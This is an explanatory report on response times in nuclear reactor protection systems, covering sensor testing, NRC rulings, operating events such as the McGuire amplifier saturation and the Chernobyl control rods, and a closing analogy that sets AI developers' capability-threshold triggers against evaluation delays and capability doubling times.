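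### Thermometers in place

A thermometer's response time depends on how fast water flows past it and how tightly it fits in its thermowell, so a laboratory test may not match its performance in the pipe. Plants therefore test resistance thermometers in place, using the loop current step response method. AMS's *RTD Response Time Testing Services* (2019) describes how technicians in the control room apply a small step in electric current, which heats the sensing wire. The wire's resistance changes with its temperature, so a recording of the resistance shows how quickly the heat escapes.

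Heat flows from the wire to the water in the test, but from the water to the wire in a real transient. The recorded curve therefore differs from the response analysts need, but both depend on the same time constants. Engineers find these by fitting a sum of exponentials to the curve, then calculate how the thermometer would respond to a change in water temperature. The calculation is reliable only if nearly all the heat takes the same path in both directions, and is less accurate if some escapes along the thermometer's sheath.

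If the fit gives time constants of 4.0 and 0.8 seconds, the delay on a long ramp is their sum, 4.8 seconds, and the thermometer takes 4.9 seconds to cover 63.2% of a step. Millstone's limit was 5.5 seconds, and its test added 10% to the measured value for uncertainty. This thermometer would pass at 5.4 seconds, but one with a measured time of 5.1 seconds would fail at 5.6.

Aging can make a thermometer less accurate without slowing it. *Degradation of nuclear plant temperature sensors* reports a laboratory program that exposed thirteen thermometers of the type used in US plants to simulated reactor temperatures. Their readings drifted by as much as 1.8 °F, but their response times hardly changed. A slower response without drift would be more worrying, because a calibration would not reveal it. For example, a thermometer that works loose in its thermowell responds late but still settles at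 the right temperature.

### Noise analysis

Pressure, flow and temperature fluctuate slightly even when a plant runs steadily. In noise analysis, engineers record these fluctuations in the sensor's output and look for the frequency above which they fade. A first-order lag passes slow fluctuations and suppresses those faster than

frequency = 1 / (2πτ)

A sensor with a time constant of 0.05 seconds starts to suppress fluctuations at about 3 cycles per second, and one with a time constant of 0.5 seconds at about 0.3 cycles per second. The method requires no access to the sensor and leaves it in service.

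A ramp test at the transmitter does not cover the long, thin sensing line through which pressure reaches most transmitters. Noise analysis includes the effects of the line's length and of any blockage or gas pocket in it, according to Hashemian's doctoral dissertation, *Measurement of Dynamic Temperatures and Pressures in Nuclear Power Plants*. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) adds that engineers can't measure these effects until the plant is running. The NRC warned in 1992 that a test made directly at the instrument would not detect the delay from a snubber, a restriction in the line that damps pressure pulses. Dirt can collect in a snubber and increase the delay.

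Noise analysis depends on the plant's own fluctuations. If they contain few fast components, a fast sensor looks slow, which is an error in the safe direction. AMS maintains that ramp, step and noise tests, which it sells, normally give comparable results if the assumptions about the sensor and the input signal hold. But the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, warned in *Investigation of Response Time Testing Requirements* (revised in 1994) that noise analysis might not reveal that a transmitter was losing its internal oil until the loss had already made it too slow at its setpoint. Presumably this is because the noise test takes place at normal operating pressure, and oil loss may slow the transmitter over only part of its range.

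### Adding the parts of a channel

Plants usually time a channel in overlapping sections, so that no relay is missed, and add the measured times. Some plants, such as Comanche Peak in Texas, exclude neutron detectors from these tests because the detectors respond almost instantly and technicians can't easily produce a test signal for them.

Adding the step response times of components in series can understate their total response time. An electronic card at Millstone contained two filters in series, with time constants of 0.1 and 0.04 seconds. Separately, the filters would reach the halfway point of a step in 0.069 and 0.028 seconds, a total of 0.097 seconds. The operator calculated that a step through both takes 0.113 seconds, because the second filter receives the gradually changing output of the first. On a long ramp, the delay is 0.14 seconds. The operator added 50% to the 0.113 seconds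 to allow for component tolerances, which gave a limit of 0.169 seconds, longer than all three times.

In *Development of Integrated Response Time Evaluation Methodology for the Plant Protection System*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2016) worked through a complete channel, the low steam generator level trip on the APR1400, a Korean pressurized water reactor. The safety analysis assumed a response time of 1.25 seconds for two events, loss of condenser vacuum and a feedwater pipe break. The designers then gave each component a time allowance, and the engineers estimated its response time by analysis and tested it. The measurements cover four channels on each of two steam generators.

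| Component | Allowance in design | Estimate | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 0.200 s | 0.200 s | 0.055 to 0.120 s |
| Signal conditioning | 0.050 s | 0.050 s | included in the next row |
| Protection computers | 0.705 s | 0.642 s | 0.603 to 0.620 s, with signal conditioning |
| Trip switchgear | 0.100 s | 0.100 s | 0.084 s |
| Whole channel | 1.055 s | 0.992 s | 0.748 to 0.819 s |

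The slowest channel's response time was 0.431 seconds under the safety analysis limit. Of this margin, 0.195 seconds came from the designers' choice of a total below 1.25 seconds, 0.063 from the analysis of the computers, and 0.173 from hardware that was faster than estimated. Comparing the slowest channel with the limit is cautious, because the trip needs only two of the four channels to agree. On the first steam generator, the second-fastest channel took 0.785 seconds.

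The estimate is useful even though the measured times were shorter. A protection computer works in fixed cycles, so a signal that arrives just after the computer has read its inputs must wait for the next cycle. A few tests could easily miss the longest wait, so Lee and colleagues analyzed the computers for the worst case.

The largest item in the channel is a deliberate delay of 0.48 seconds, about half the estimated total, which would be 0.512 seconds without it. Lee and colleagues don't explain the delay, but it is most likely meant to prevent spurious trips. The water in a steam generator is boiling, and its measured level can dip briefly when the steam flow changes, even if there is no shortage of water. The computer can ignore a short dip if it waits and trips the reactor only when the signal is still low. Some Westinghouse plants use a much longer delay for a low-level signal at low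 power, when the core produces less heat and the remaining water lasts longer.

A 0.48-second channel delay is acceptable only where the variable changes slowly. In the NRC table for one US plant, the limit is 1.15 seconds for both the high pressurizer pressure and low steam generator level trips, so the Korean design total of 1.055 seconds would meet it. But the limit for the variable overpower trip is only 0.55 seconds, about the same as for low coolant flow. A 0.48-second delay in the overpower channel would leave 0.07 seconds for everything else, which is less than the Korean switchgear alone takes.

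### Rod drop and scram times

In a pressurized water reactor, technicians time the fall of the control rods with the reactor shut down but hot and all the coolant pumps running, because the upward flow of water slows the rods. They raise a rod fully, cut the power to the coils that hold it up and record the signal from the position indicator, a stack of coils around the housing in which the top of the drive rod moves. The falling drive rod induces a voltage roughly proportional to its speed. The voltage rises as the rod accelerates, drops sharply when the rod enters the dashpot and returns to zero when it stops.

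The drop time runs from the loss of coil voltage until the rod reaches the dashpot, roughly the interval for which the Summer analysts allow 2.7 seconds. The shape of the trace is also useful because a rod that rubs against its guide tube may slow partway through its fall even if its total drop time is acceptable.

The standard license conditions for Westinghouse plants require this test on every rod before startup whenever workers have removed the reactor vessel's head, which normally means after each refueling. The test measures how the rods fall into fuel that has just been loaded. If fuel assemblies bow during the following months and squeeze the guide tubes, the next scheduled test may be more than a year away. The test also does not reproduce an earthquake or a large pipe break, which could push the guide tubes out of line while the rods are falling.

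In a boiling water reactor, switches along each rod's drive record when the rod passes set positions. Operators time all the rods after refueling, then time a sample at intervals during operation. A sample can miss slow rods. For example, if 10 of a reactor's 185 rods had become slow and operators tested 19 at random, they would have about a one in three chance of missing all 10.

The 10 rods would have little effect on the average speed. If they take 1.10 seconds to reach a certain depth and the others take 0.75, the true average is 0.77 seconds. With the operating limits used earlier for the boiling water reactor, an average that is 0.02 seconds too low would make the limit on the critical power ratio only about 0.006 too low. A cluster of slow rods would be more serious because the fuel near them would lose power later than predicted from the average, so the standard specifications also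 restrict how many slow rods may be next to each other.

### The case for ending sensor tests

Rod tests have no obvious substitute, but the industry has long argued that calibration can replace response time tests of pressure sensors. These tests need special equipment and often outside contractors, expose workers to radiation and create opportunities for mistakes. Millstone tested each transmitter only once every three or four refuelings. Plants calibrate sensors more often and compare the readings of parallel channels even more often.

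The argument for skipping response time tests relies on a clause in the IEEE's 1977 standard on periodic testing, which lets plants omit them if any unacceptable slowing also changes performance in a way that routine tests can detect. EPRI therefore looked for failures that slow a sensor without changing its reading. It also reviewed about 4,200 response time measurements from 39 plants and found no sensor that had exceeded its time limit. Other checks had found the sensors that did fail.

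If the 4,200 tests were independent, zero failures would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,400 per test, with 95% confidence. But many were presumably repeats on the same sensors, and the limits were sometimes generous. Millstone's data sheets set a limit of 0.5 seconds for pressurizer pressure transmitters that typically took 0.04 to 0.05, so a transmitter could have taken nine times as long as usual and still passed. The record is therefore better evidence that plants had plenty of margin than that sensors don't slow down.

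Calibration also reveals slowness only indirectly. Technicians apply known pressures and compare the settled readings, so they find a slow sensor only if the same fault has shifted its reading or the delay is long enough to notice. Most of the technicians Green and colleagues surveyed put that delay at up to 5 seconds, far longer than a healthy transmitter takes to respond.

In their own report, WCAP-13632, Westinghouse plant owners extended EPRI's work to sensors that EPRI had not studied. The NRC's *Review of Westinghouse Electric Corporation Topical Report* (1995) accepted that periodic tests of the listed pressure sensors could end, subject to four conditions covering faults that calibration might miss.

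| Possible fault | Why calibration may miss it | NRC condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow oil leak in a Rosemount transmitter | The reading may stay correct while the response slows | Monitor drift, or train staff and calibrate with a step or fast ramp while watching input and output together |
| Wrong setting of an adjustable damping control | It changes the speed but not the settled reading | Secure the setting, or do a hydraulic response test after every calibration |
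| Crimped capillary tube | Some calibrations bypass the tube | Test after installation and after any work that could damage the tube |
| Slow new or refurbished sensor | It has no earlier measurement for comparison | Do a hydraulic response test before installation |

The damping control shows most clearly that an accurate transmitter can still respond too slowly. If a technician accidentally sets the time constant to 1.0 second instead of 0.1, every steady reading remains correct, but on a ramp of 50 psi per second the reading trails by 50 psi instead of 5. EPRI concluded that ramp, step and noise tests can detect such a mistake, but drift monitoring can't.

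EPRI contradicted itself on oil leaks. It concluded both that neither calibration nor drift monitoring could detect a slow leak under pressure and that periodic drift monitoring could find oil loss in Rosemount transmitters before their response slowed. The NRC accepted drift monitoring but required it for all models in four Rosemount series, including those made after July 1989, because it considered oil loss possible in any of them.

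The plant owners also offered a calculation in which the sensor, signal conditioning and logic each took five times as long as their allowances. They combined the results as a "root mean square" and found that every trip still met its limit. This is weak support because delays in a chain add directly. If the allowances were 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 seconds, the fivefold delays would total 1.75 seconds. The square root of the sum of their squares is only 1.15 seconds, and a literal root mean square is 0.66 seconds, less than the 1.00-second delay of the slowest component. Using the square root of the sum of squares makes sense only if all three are unlikely to slow down together. The NRC noted that the calculation was not part of the justification for ending the tests.

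### Allocated values

Once a plant stops testing a sensor's response time, it uses an allocated response time, a fixed figure that engineers add to the measured time of the rest of the channel. The figure can come from past tests, other measurements or the manufacturer's specification. The NRC changed the wording of the requirement so that plants "verify" the response time instead of testing it. If a sensor slows in service, the calculated total stays within the limit even when the channel's actual response time exceeds it, so the plant depends on calibration, drift monitoring and the other conditions to detect the slowing.

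At Millstone, the operator took the slowest measured response time in each group of transmitters, added roughly 50% and capped the result at the manufacturer's figure. It allocated 0.1 seconds for pressurizer pressure, 0.2 for coolant flow and 0.5 for steam generator level. After the NRC asked how the values had been chosen, the operator raised the figure for containment pressure from 0.120 to 0.150 seconds.

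The operator rejected a statistical method because there were too few measurements. For example, if four tests averaged 0.10 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.025, engineers would have to add about 5.1 standard deviations to cover 95% of such sensors with 95% confidence. That gives 0.23 seconds, more than the manufacturer's figure of 0.2. Plants also use the allocation to judge replacement transmitters, so a defective one might pass if the allocation is very high. If it is too low, good spares might fail, and the plant would have to run with one channel in the tripped state until it found a faster transmitter.

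### Replacement parts and the 2019 method

The NRC's approvals covered specific models, so a plant that replaced an obsolete transmitter with a new type needed a new approval to avoid response time testing. The Technical Specifications Task Force proposed a standard method, TSTF-569, that plants could apply themselves. Under this method, engineers review any test data, analyze how each component can fail, identify faults that other checks would miss, and compare the new sensor with one that the earlier reports covered. The NRC approved the method in August 2019 in its *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*.

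The NRC corrected the industry's account of the earlier approvals, saying it had accepted reports on particular equipment that drew on EPRI's work but had never approved EPRI's method itself. The new approval applies to pressure sensors at Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants, and to the electronics between the sensor and the final device at Westinghouse plants only. It excludes resistance thermometers, which can read correctly even when they respond slowly.

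A fault in a digital replacement can make its microprocessor run more slowly without stopping it, so the device may give correct answers late. The NRC told licensees to consider such faults and record which of the device's self-tests would detect them. It also warned that the method might be inadequate for future technologies too different from current ones for a meaningful comparison.

Each plant has to apply to use the method. The operator of Comanche Peak applied in July 2020, and Vistra OpCo's *Supplement to License Amendment Request (LAR) 20-001* (2020) added the revised explanatory text for the license in August. Under that text, engineers may still time a channel in overlapping sections or add allocated figures to measured ones. They must check an allocated figure before putting the component into service, and again after any maintenance that could slow the component, such as replacing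 a transmitter's sensing assembly.

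## Operating events in which the time allowance was wrong

Testing a component against a limit can't reveal an error in the limit or a fault outside the tested part. Reports of operating events have exposed several of both, most of them in ways the accident models had not included. The reports can't show how often such problems occur, because plants report only the faults they find.

### A setpoint that stopped falling

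On July 17, 1991, Duke Power told the NRC that the overtemperature delta-T trip at its McGuire and Catawba plants might not work over the full range of coolant temperatures. The trip's setpoint is meant to fall as the average coolant temperature rises. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991), the setpoint stopped falling above about 597 °F at McGuire and 592 °F at Catawba, although the circuit had to work from 530 to 630 °F.

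The fault was in the amplifier that applies lead-lag compensation to the temperature signal. The signal is 0 volts at 530 °F and 10 volts at 630 °F, and the amplifier can output at most 10 volts. If its gain (the factor by which it multiplies a steady signal) is more than 1, the output reaches 10 volts before the temperature reaches 630 °F. The amplifier then saturates, and its output stays at 10 volts even if the water gets hotter.

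The two temperatures give the gains. At 597 °F the signal is 6.7 volts, so the gain was about 1.49 at McGuire, and the same calculation gives 1.61 at Catawba. Westinghouse had originally set the gain below 1, with a setpoint that fell by 1.33 points per degree. Duke raised this coefficient, K2, to 2.22 at McGuire in 1983, when the plant adopted a new type of fuel. It raised K2 to 2.40 at Catawba in 1983 or 1984, after a transient at McGuire showed that the setpoints needed changing. At both plants, Duke made the change by increasing the amplifier's gain. Dividing each gain by the factor by which K2 rose gives an original gain of 0.89 at both plants, which agrees with the NRC's account.

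The larger K2 should have made the setpoint fall faster, but saturation limited how far it could fall. If the normal average temperature is 588 °F and the setpoint at that temperature is 120% of full-power delta-T, a rise in temperature at McGuire could lower the setpoint by only 9 × 2.22 = 20 points, to 100%. If a control rod withdrawal began at 60% power, delta-T would then have to climb to 100% to cause this trip, even if the coolant was already too hot for that much power. The NRC was most concerned about certain rod withdrawals in which this trip could be the main protection.

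The fault had existed since 1983 at McGuire and since startup at Catawba. Engineers found it only when they recalculated the McGuire circuit for a new fuel load. If every channel had the same gain, the channels would all have agreed, so routine comparisons would not have revealed the fault and voting between channels would not have protected against it. Two days after its report, Duke replaced the resistors that set the gain. By the end of July, Commonwealth Edison had found similar conditions at Byron and Braidwood in Illinois.

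### Saturation during a fast rise

Keeping the gain below 1 prevents saturation only when the temperature is steady. On a ramp, the lead-lag circuit's output runs ahead of the true temperature and can reach 10 volts much sooner. A Westinghouse bulletin circulated by the NRC (1992) gives an example with a lead of 28 seconds, a lag of 4 seconds and a gain of 0.8. The temperature starts at 580 °F and rises by 2 °F per second, as it might if a control rod withdrew. Westinghouse found that the amplifier saturates after about 14 seconds, when the actual temperature is only 608 °F.

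The ramp formula for a lead-lag circuit gives the same result. The bulletin uses the same range of 530 to 630 °F for 0 to 10 volts, so 580 °F is 5 volts and each degree is 0.1 volts. The output after t seconds is

0.8 × [5 + 0.2 × (t + 24 × (1 − e^(−t/4)))]

and it reaches 10 volts at 14.2 seconds, with the input at 608.4 °F. The next table applies the formula to the gains calculated above for McGuire and Catawba, assuming the same lead and lag.

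| Gain | Steady temperature at which the amplifier saturates | Time to saturation on the ramp | Actual temperature by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Westinghouse example) | never, within the range | 14.2 s | 608 °F |
| 1.49 (McGuire) | 597 °F | 1.4 s | 583 °F |
| 1.61 (Catawba) | 592 °F | 0.9 s | 582 °F |

Early saturation does not by itself delay a trip, because the setpoint falls early too. It does harm if the setpoint stops falling before it is low enough to trip the reactor. Westinghouse therefore accepted that the amplifier might saturate in a fast transient, but recommended that the setpoint reach zero before saturation.

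To do this, engineers move some of the gain to the next amplifier, which adds up the terms of the setpoint. K2 depends on the product of the two gains, so halving the first and doubling the second leaves it unchanged. The second amplifier also multiplies the fixed term and the terms for pressure and neutron flux, so the engineers reduce those to match. They then check the worst combination, in which pressure is at the top of its range, usually 2,500 psig, and the flux term is zero, because both conditions keep the setpoint high. The scaling is correct if the setpoint still reaches zero by the time the temperature amplifier puts out 10 volts.

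Westinghouse also analyzed the possible effects of the old scaling and concluded that the DNBR could fall below the design value of 1.3 but not below 1.0. The plants had therefore not met their safety criterion for this case, though the calculation did not predict that the cooling would fail. The NRC warned that Westinghouse's general analysis might not cover the worst conditions at every affected plant.

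### Settings that differed from the analysis

At Beaver Valley, the safety analyses used the exact time constants in the license, but technicians at Unit 1 could not always set them exactly. The plant's older Westinghouse equipment adjusts in steps, so a setting is only guaranteed to be within 10% of the desired value. Technicians had always chosen the nearest available setting, which was not necessarily on the safe side. *Response to Oral Request for Information Regarding License Amendment Request* (Jain, 1999), sent to the NRC on behalf of the plant's owner, included a Westinghouse paper on the problem.

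If the overtemperature trip's 30-second lead is 10% too short and its 4-second lag 10% too long, the average temperature signal runs 22.6 seconds ahead on a long ramp instead of 26, so the trip comes 3.4 seconds late. The low steam pressure signal has a lead of 50 seconds and a lag of 5, and the same errors would delay it by 5.5 seconds. These delays are large compared with the total of 8.5 seconds that the Summer analysts allowed for the overtemperature trip.

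Westinghouse maintained that the analyses were still conservative enough. Analysts set only the most important quantities to unfavorable values and use normal values for the rest, including all the time constants. The trip setpoint therefore has an allowance for instrument error, but the circuit's timing has none. Little evidence supports Westinghouse's position. Another utility had asked for a new analysis with a 5% band around each time constant, and the DNBR margin fell slightly. That band is half as wide as the one at Beaver Valley, and the analysis was for a different plant.

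Westinghouse recommended writing the license values as minimums for leads and maximums for lags, and setting the equipment on the safe side of those limits. This doesn't work for every design, since the later AP1000 has temperature time constants with no safe side.

An error in a reading can also delay a trip. A second Westinghouse document enclosed by Jain described a problem at Diablo Canyon in California. In one coolant loop, the hot-leg thermometers read lower than the true average because the water in the pipe was not fully mixed. The plant also used one reference temperature for all its loops, but Westinghouse had assumed each loop would use its own full-power reading. If a loop normally reads below the reference, its setpoint is too high, and the reactor may trip late.

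The delay is the error divided by the rate of rise. If the temperature reads 2 °F low and rises by 0.2 °F per second, the reading reaches any given value 10 seconds late. If the temperature rises ten times as fast, the reading is only one second late, but in both cases the water is 2 °F too hot at the trip. At Diablo Canyon, operators were running the reactor 4 °F cooler than the license allowed, which was enough to offset the error.

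Hot-leg readings can also fall by several degrees as the fuel burns, even at constant power. Engineers who adjusted the trip only at the start of a fuel cycle would not have allowed for this change, so Westinghouse recommended checking the temperatures at least every three months.

### A limit that counted the same seconds twice

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the disagreement was over when the response time begins. The owner was replacing the thermometers for the overtemperature trip with ones that met new environmental requirements. The old thermometers responded in about 1.5 seconds, and the new ones took up to 3.4 seconds. The owner asked for a license limit of 5 seconds, which seemed cautious because the accident analysis assumed 6.

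The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1985) divides the 6 seconds Westinghouse had allowed into 2 seconds for water to travel through the bypass pipes to the thermometers, 2 for the thermometers, and 2 for the electronics, the breakers and the loss of coil voltage. The license defines response time as starting at the sensor, which excludes the water's travel time. A channel at the proposed limit of 5 seconds would therefore take 7 seconds in total, one more than the analysis assumed. The existing limit for Unit 1 was 6 seconds, which allowed a total of 8.

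The NRC approved a limit of 4 seconds. The real channels were probably fast enough, because Westinghouse said the electronics and breakers needed only a few hundred milliseconds of the 2 seconds allotted to them. With the slowest new thermometer, the total would be about 5.7 seconds. The owner also submitted a new analysis in which the DNBR stayed above 1.3 even with a 9-second delay. That analysis might have justified a license limit of 7 seconds, but NRC staff wanted more time to review it.

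Salem later removed the bypass pipes and mounted thermometers in the hot-leg scoops that had fed the pipes. *Summary of Meeting with Combustion Engineering (CE) on RTD Bypass Elimination* (Newberry, 1989) includes the company's slides on the results. The total stayed at 6 seconds, but the times that made it up changed.

| Part of the delay | With bypass pipes | Without bypass pipes |
|---|---|---|
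| Water reaching the thermometer | 2 s | 0.25 s |
| Thermometer response | 3 s | 4.75 s |
| Electronics, breakers and release of the rods | 1 s | 1 s |

The specified thermometer response time was 4.0 seconds, and the installed thermometers took between 1.7 and 4.0 seconds. One had initially failed, with its two sensing elements taking 6.6 and 9.3 seconds, both longer than the allowance for the whole channel. Workers found that the thermometer had a bent tip and an adapter of the wrong length, and they replaced it and its thermowell.

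### Sensors that slowed down

On September 25, 1991, the operator of Oyster Creek, a boiling water reactor in New Jersey, began to shut the plant down because seven of eight pressure sensors were too slow. The sensors detect a break in the pipes of the isolation condenser, which removes heat from the reactor after a shutdown. The NRC (1992) reported that snubbers in the sensing lines were causing the delay. Because the snubbers had slowed nearly all the sensors, a vote between the sensors would have been slow too. The plant's newer sensors did not need snubbers, so the operator removed them.

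Rosemount pressure transmitters can respond more slowly if they lose the oil that carries pressure to the sensing element. This problem took much longer to come to light. NRC inspectors alleged that Rosemount had known about it since about August 1984 but did not inform all its customers until December 1988. The faults had appeared mainly in transmitters that plants returned for analysis. The NRC sent a bulletin to all operating plants in March 1990 (NRC, 1990) and followed it with a supplement in December 1992 (NRC, 1992). NRC's *Issue 176* describes a later review of whether those actions were adequate for transmitters made before July 11, 1989.

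More than five years passed between the first known faults and the bulletin. During that time, a plant with an affected transmitter could have relied on a response time that the transmitter no longer met. The returned transmitters are poor evidence of how many were slow, because plants return instruments they already suspect. Transmitters that had small leaks but still read correctly would usually have stayed in service.

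### Rods that start late or stop short

The last part of the time allowance is the movement of the rods. At Brunswick Unit 1, a boiling water reactor in North Carolina, routine tests in January 1996 showed a significant increase in the time the rods took to move the first 5% of the way in. The NRC's *Operating Reactors Events Briefing 96-01* (1996) attributes the delay to rubber diaphragms sticking to their brass seats in the pilot valves, which start the scram by releasing air pressure. Here the routine tests did measure the part that had changed, and they revealed the fault before it could delay a scram in an accident.

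Rods in several pressurized water reactors started to fall on time but didn't reach the bottom. On December 18, 1995, South Texas Unit 1 tripped from full power and three rods stopped 6 steps (3.75 inches) short, according to the NRC (1996). Six weeks later, operators at Wolf Creek in Kansas tripped the reactor from 80% power, and five rods stopped between 6 and 18 steps (3.75 to 11.25 inches) short. The operators added boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the coolant to make up for the rods that weren't fully inserted. The rods sank to the bottom by themselves within 78 minutes.

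The cause was bent guide tubes in the fuel assemblies, which had been under compression. At Wolf Creek, the assemblies had grown more than expected during operation, which increased the compression. At North Anna in Virginia, workers could not pull two new control rods out of used fuel assemblies with the normal tool. The same rods moved freely in other assemblies, while another rod stuck in the two original assemblies.

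The drop-time test had missed the problem at South Texas because it ends when the rod enters the dashpot, 38 steps above the bottom. The rods reached the dashpot as quickly as before and then stopped inside it, but their test traces lacked the small bounce that normally occurs when a rod assembly hits the fuel below. Later tests showed that the problem was not limited to the most heavily used fuel. The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Control Rod Insertion Problems* (1997) gives the results, with fuel use measured in megawatt-days of heat per metric ton of uranium.

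| Date | South Texas unit | Rods that stopped short | Steps from the bottom | Lowest fuel use among the affected assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1995, trip and later tests | 1 | 4 | 6 | above 42,880 |
| March 1996 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 43,500 |
| May 1996 | 1 | 11 | 6 or 12 | 32,200 |
| January 1997 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 26,100 |
| February 1997 | 2 | 5 | 6 or 12 | 39,800 |

South Texas has a 14-foot core instead of the usual 12-foot one, and its assemblies did not resist buckling well enough, so these figures do not apply directly to other plants. In 1996 tests at other plants, no more rods stopped short and every drop time was within its limit, but there were problems that could not be seen from drop times alone. The force needed to move the rods through the dashpot was above the accepted level at three plants and higher than normal at six more. At several plants, rods in the spent fuel pool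 could not fully enter the assemblies under their own weight.

A rod stuck near the bottom does little harm. By the formula used earlier for shutdown reactivity, a rod 18 steps from the bottom of a 12-foot core provides 99.7% of its full effect if the flux is symmetrical, and 99% if the flux is skewed toward the bottom. One Wolf Creek rod had a more serious problem in a later cold test, when it stopped 90 steps up and took two hours to sink to 30. At 90 steps, a rod would provide about 71% of its full effect with the symmetrical flux and 47% with the skewed flux. An analysis that allows for one completely stuck rod covers this case, but it might not cover many rods stuck at that height.

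In 1997 the NRC proposed that plants repeat the rod tests during the fuel cycle as well as after refueling. The first test would come when heavily used fuel had produced 25,000 megawatt-days per ton in 14-foot cores, and 35,000 or 40,000 in 12-foot cores, depending on the assembly design. Plants would test again after every additional 2,500 megawatt-days per ton.

In a much larger failure at a boiling water reactor, 76 of 185 control rods had not inserted fully during a scram. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists a July 1980 bulletin on the event. An accident analysis that assumes the rods fall slowly, or that a single rod sticks, does not represent what happened.

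### Chernobyl

The control rods at Chernobyl Unit 4, in Ukraine, were too slow to stop the accident of April 26, 1986, and at first they may have made it worse. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils in channels through blocks of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons, so the water acts mainly as an absorber. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons and reactivity rises. In a US boiling water reactor, extra steam has the opposite effect.

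HWiNFO gives an insertion time of 18 seconds for the rods in the 7-meter-high core. An operator pressed the trip button at 1:23:40, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts. Explosions destroyed the reactor about six or seven seconds after the operator pressed the button.

If the rods had moved at a constant speed, they would have been 17% inserted after three seconds and 36% inserted after six and a half. With a symmetrical flux, they would have provided about 3% and 24% of their full shutdown effect at those times. The real flux was not symmetrical, so these figures only indicate how little the rods could do in the time. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that the rods were about halfway down when fuel channels ruptured, lifting the reactor's support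 plate and jamming the rods.

The rods also had a design fault. A length of graphite below the absorbing part of each rod kept water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn. The graphite did not reach the bottom of the core, so a column of water remained beneath it. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the bottom of the core lost an absorber before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) found that the rods could add reactivity in the lower part of the core in this way. The size of the effect depended on the power distribution and on how the operators were running the reactor, and that night they had withdrawn almost all of the rods.

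Experts disagree about whether the rods started the runaway. Some think slowing pumps and slightly warmer water caused boiling at the bottom of the core, which spread up the channels and raised the power. Others think the rods triggered it after the operator pressed the button. The trip would have failed either way, because the rods were too slow to stop the power rise in the first case and added to it in the second.

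The simple margin formulas assume that a shutdown slows the rise in power as soon as the rods take effect. At Chernobyl, the first movement of the rods could speed up the rise. An earlier trip would have helped if enough rods had still been partly in the core, but with nearly all of them withdrawn, a lower trip setpoint would have caused the same acceleration sooner.

Engineers later removed most of the positive effect in the remaining RBMK reactors by changing the rods and limiting how far operators could withdraw them. They also cut the normal insertion time to about 12 seconds and added a separate group of fast rods that enter the core in about 2.5 seconds, close to the 2.7 seconds that the Summer analysts allow for a pressurized water reactor.

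## AI capability thresholds and the time needed to act on them

Several AI developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will strengthen their safeguards or stop development. Like trip setpoints, these thresholds must allow for response time. Models keep improving while people test them, interpret the results and carry out a halt, so a developer that waits until a model reaches the dangerous level will act too late.

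| Reactor trip | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|
| Process variable, such as pressure | A capability, such as hacking or AI research |
| Sensor | An evaluation, meaning a set of tasks that testers give to a model |
| Safety limit | The capability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough |
| Trip setpoint | The evaluation result at which the developer has promised to act |
| Response time | The interval between evaluations, plus the time for testing, deciding and halting |
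| Control rods | Stopping the training of a model or withdrawing it from use |

### The trigger as a share of the limit

Suppose a capability doubles every T months, and D months pass between crossing the trigger and completing the halt. The capability then grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before the halt takes effect, just as reactor power with a constant period multiplies during a delay. The highest safe trigger is

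limit × 2^(−D/T)

The delay, D, includes the whole interval between evaluations, because a model may pass the trigger the day after a test. In an invented example, a developer tests its best model every three months, and testing, deciding and halting take half a month each, so D is 4.5 months. The trigger then has to be at 0.64 of the limit if capability doubles every seven months, 0.46 if it doubles every four months, and 0.34 if it doubles every 89 days. Monthly tests would cut D to 2.5 months and, for a four-month doubling time, raise the trigger from 0.46 to 0.65 of the limit.

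The formula needs a capability scale on which doubling is meaningful. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides one with the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As an illustration, if danger began at a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, a four-month doubling time would put the trigger at 73 hours. Experts have not agreed on where danger begins.

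### How fast the measured capability has grown

METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon on its software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies a similar method to hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

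| Trend | Doubling time | Highest trigger with D = 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 0.62 of the limit |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 0.48 |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 0.34 |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 0.68 |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 0.51 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 0.58 |

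A trigger set at 0.62 of the limit using the long trend would have been about 80% too high if the 89-day rate was the true one. The choice of trend therefore matters as much as any single delay in the chain.

These estimates are fragile. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its figure for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had been timed with people, and METR estimated how long a person would need for the rest. AISI had six tasks of eight hours or more, and its cap of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) on the text each model could process understates what the models can do. But AISI's pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and its analysis of METR's data since late 2024 gave 4.2 months.

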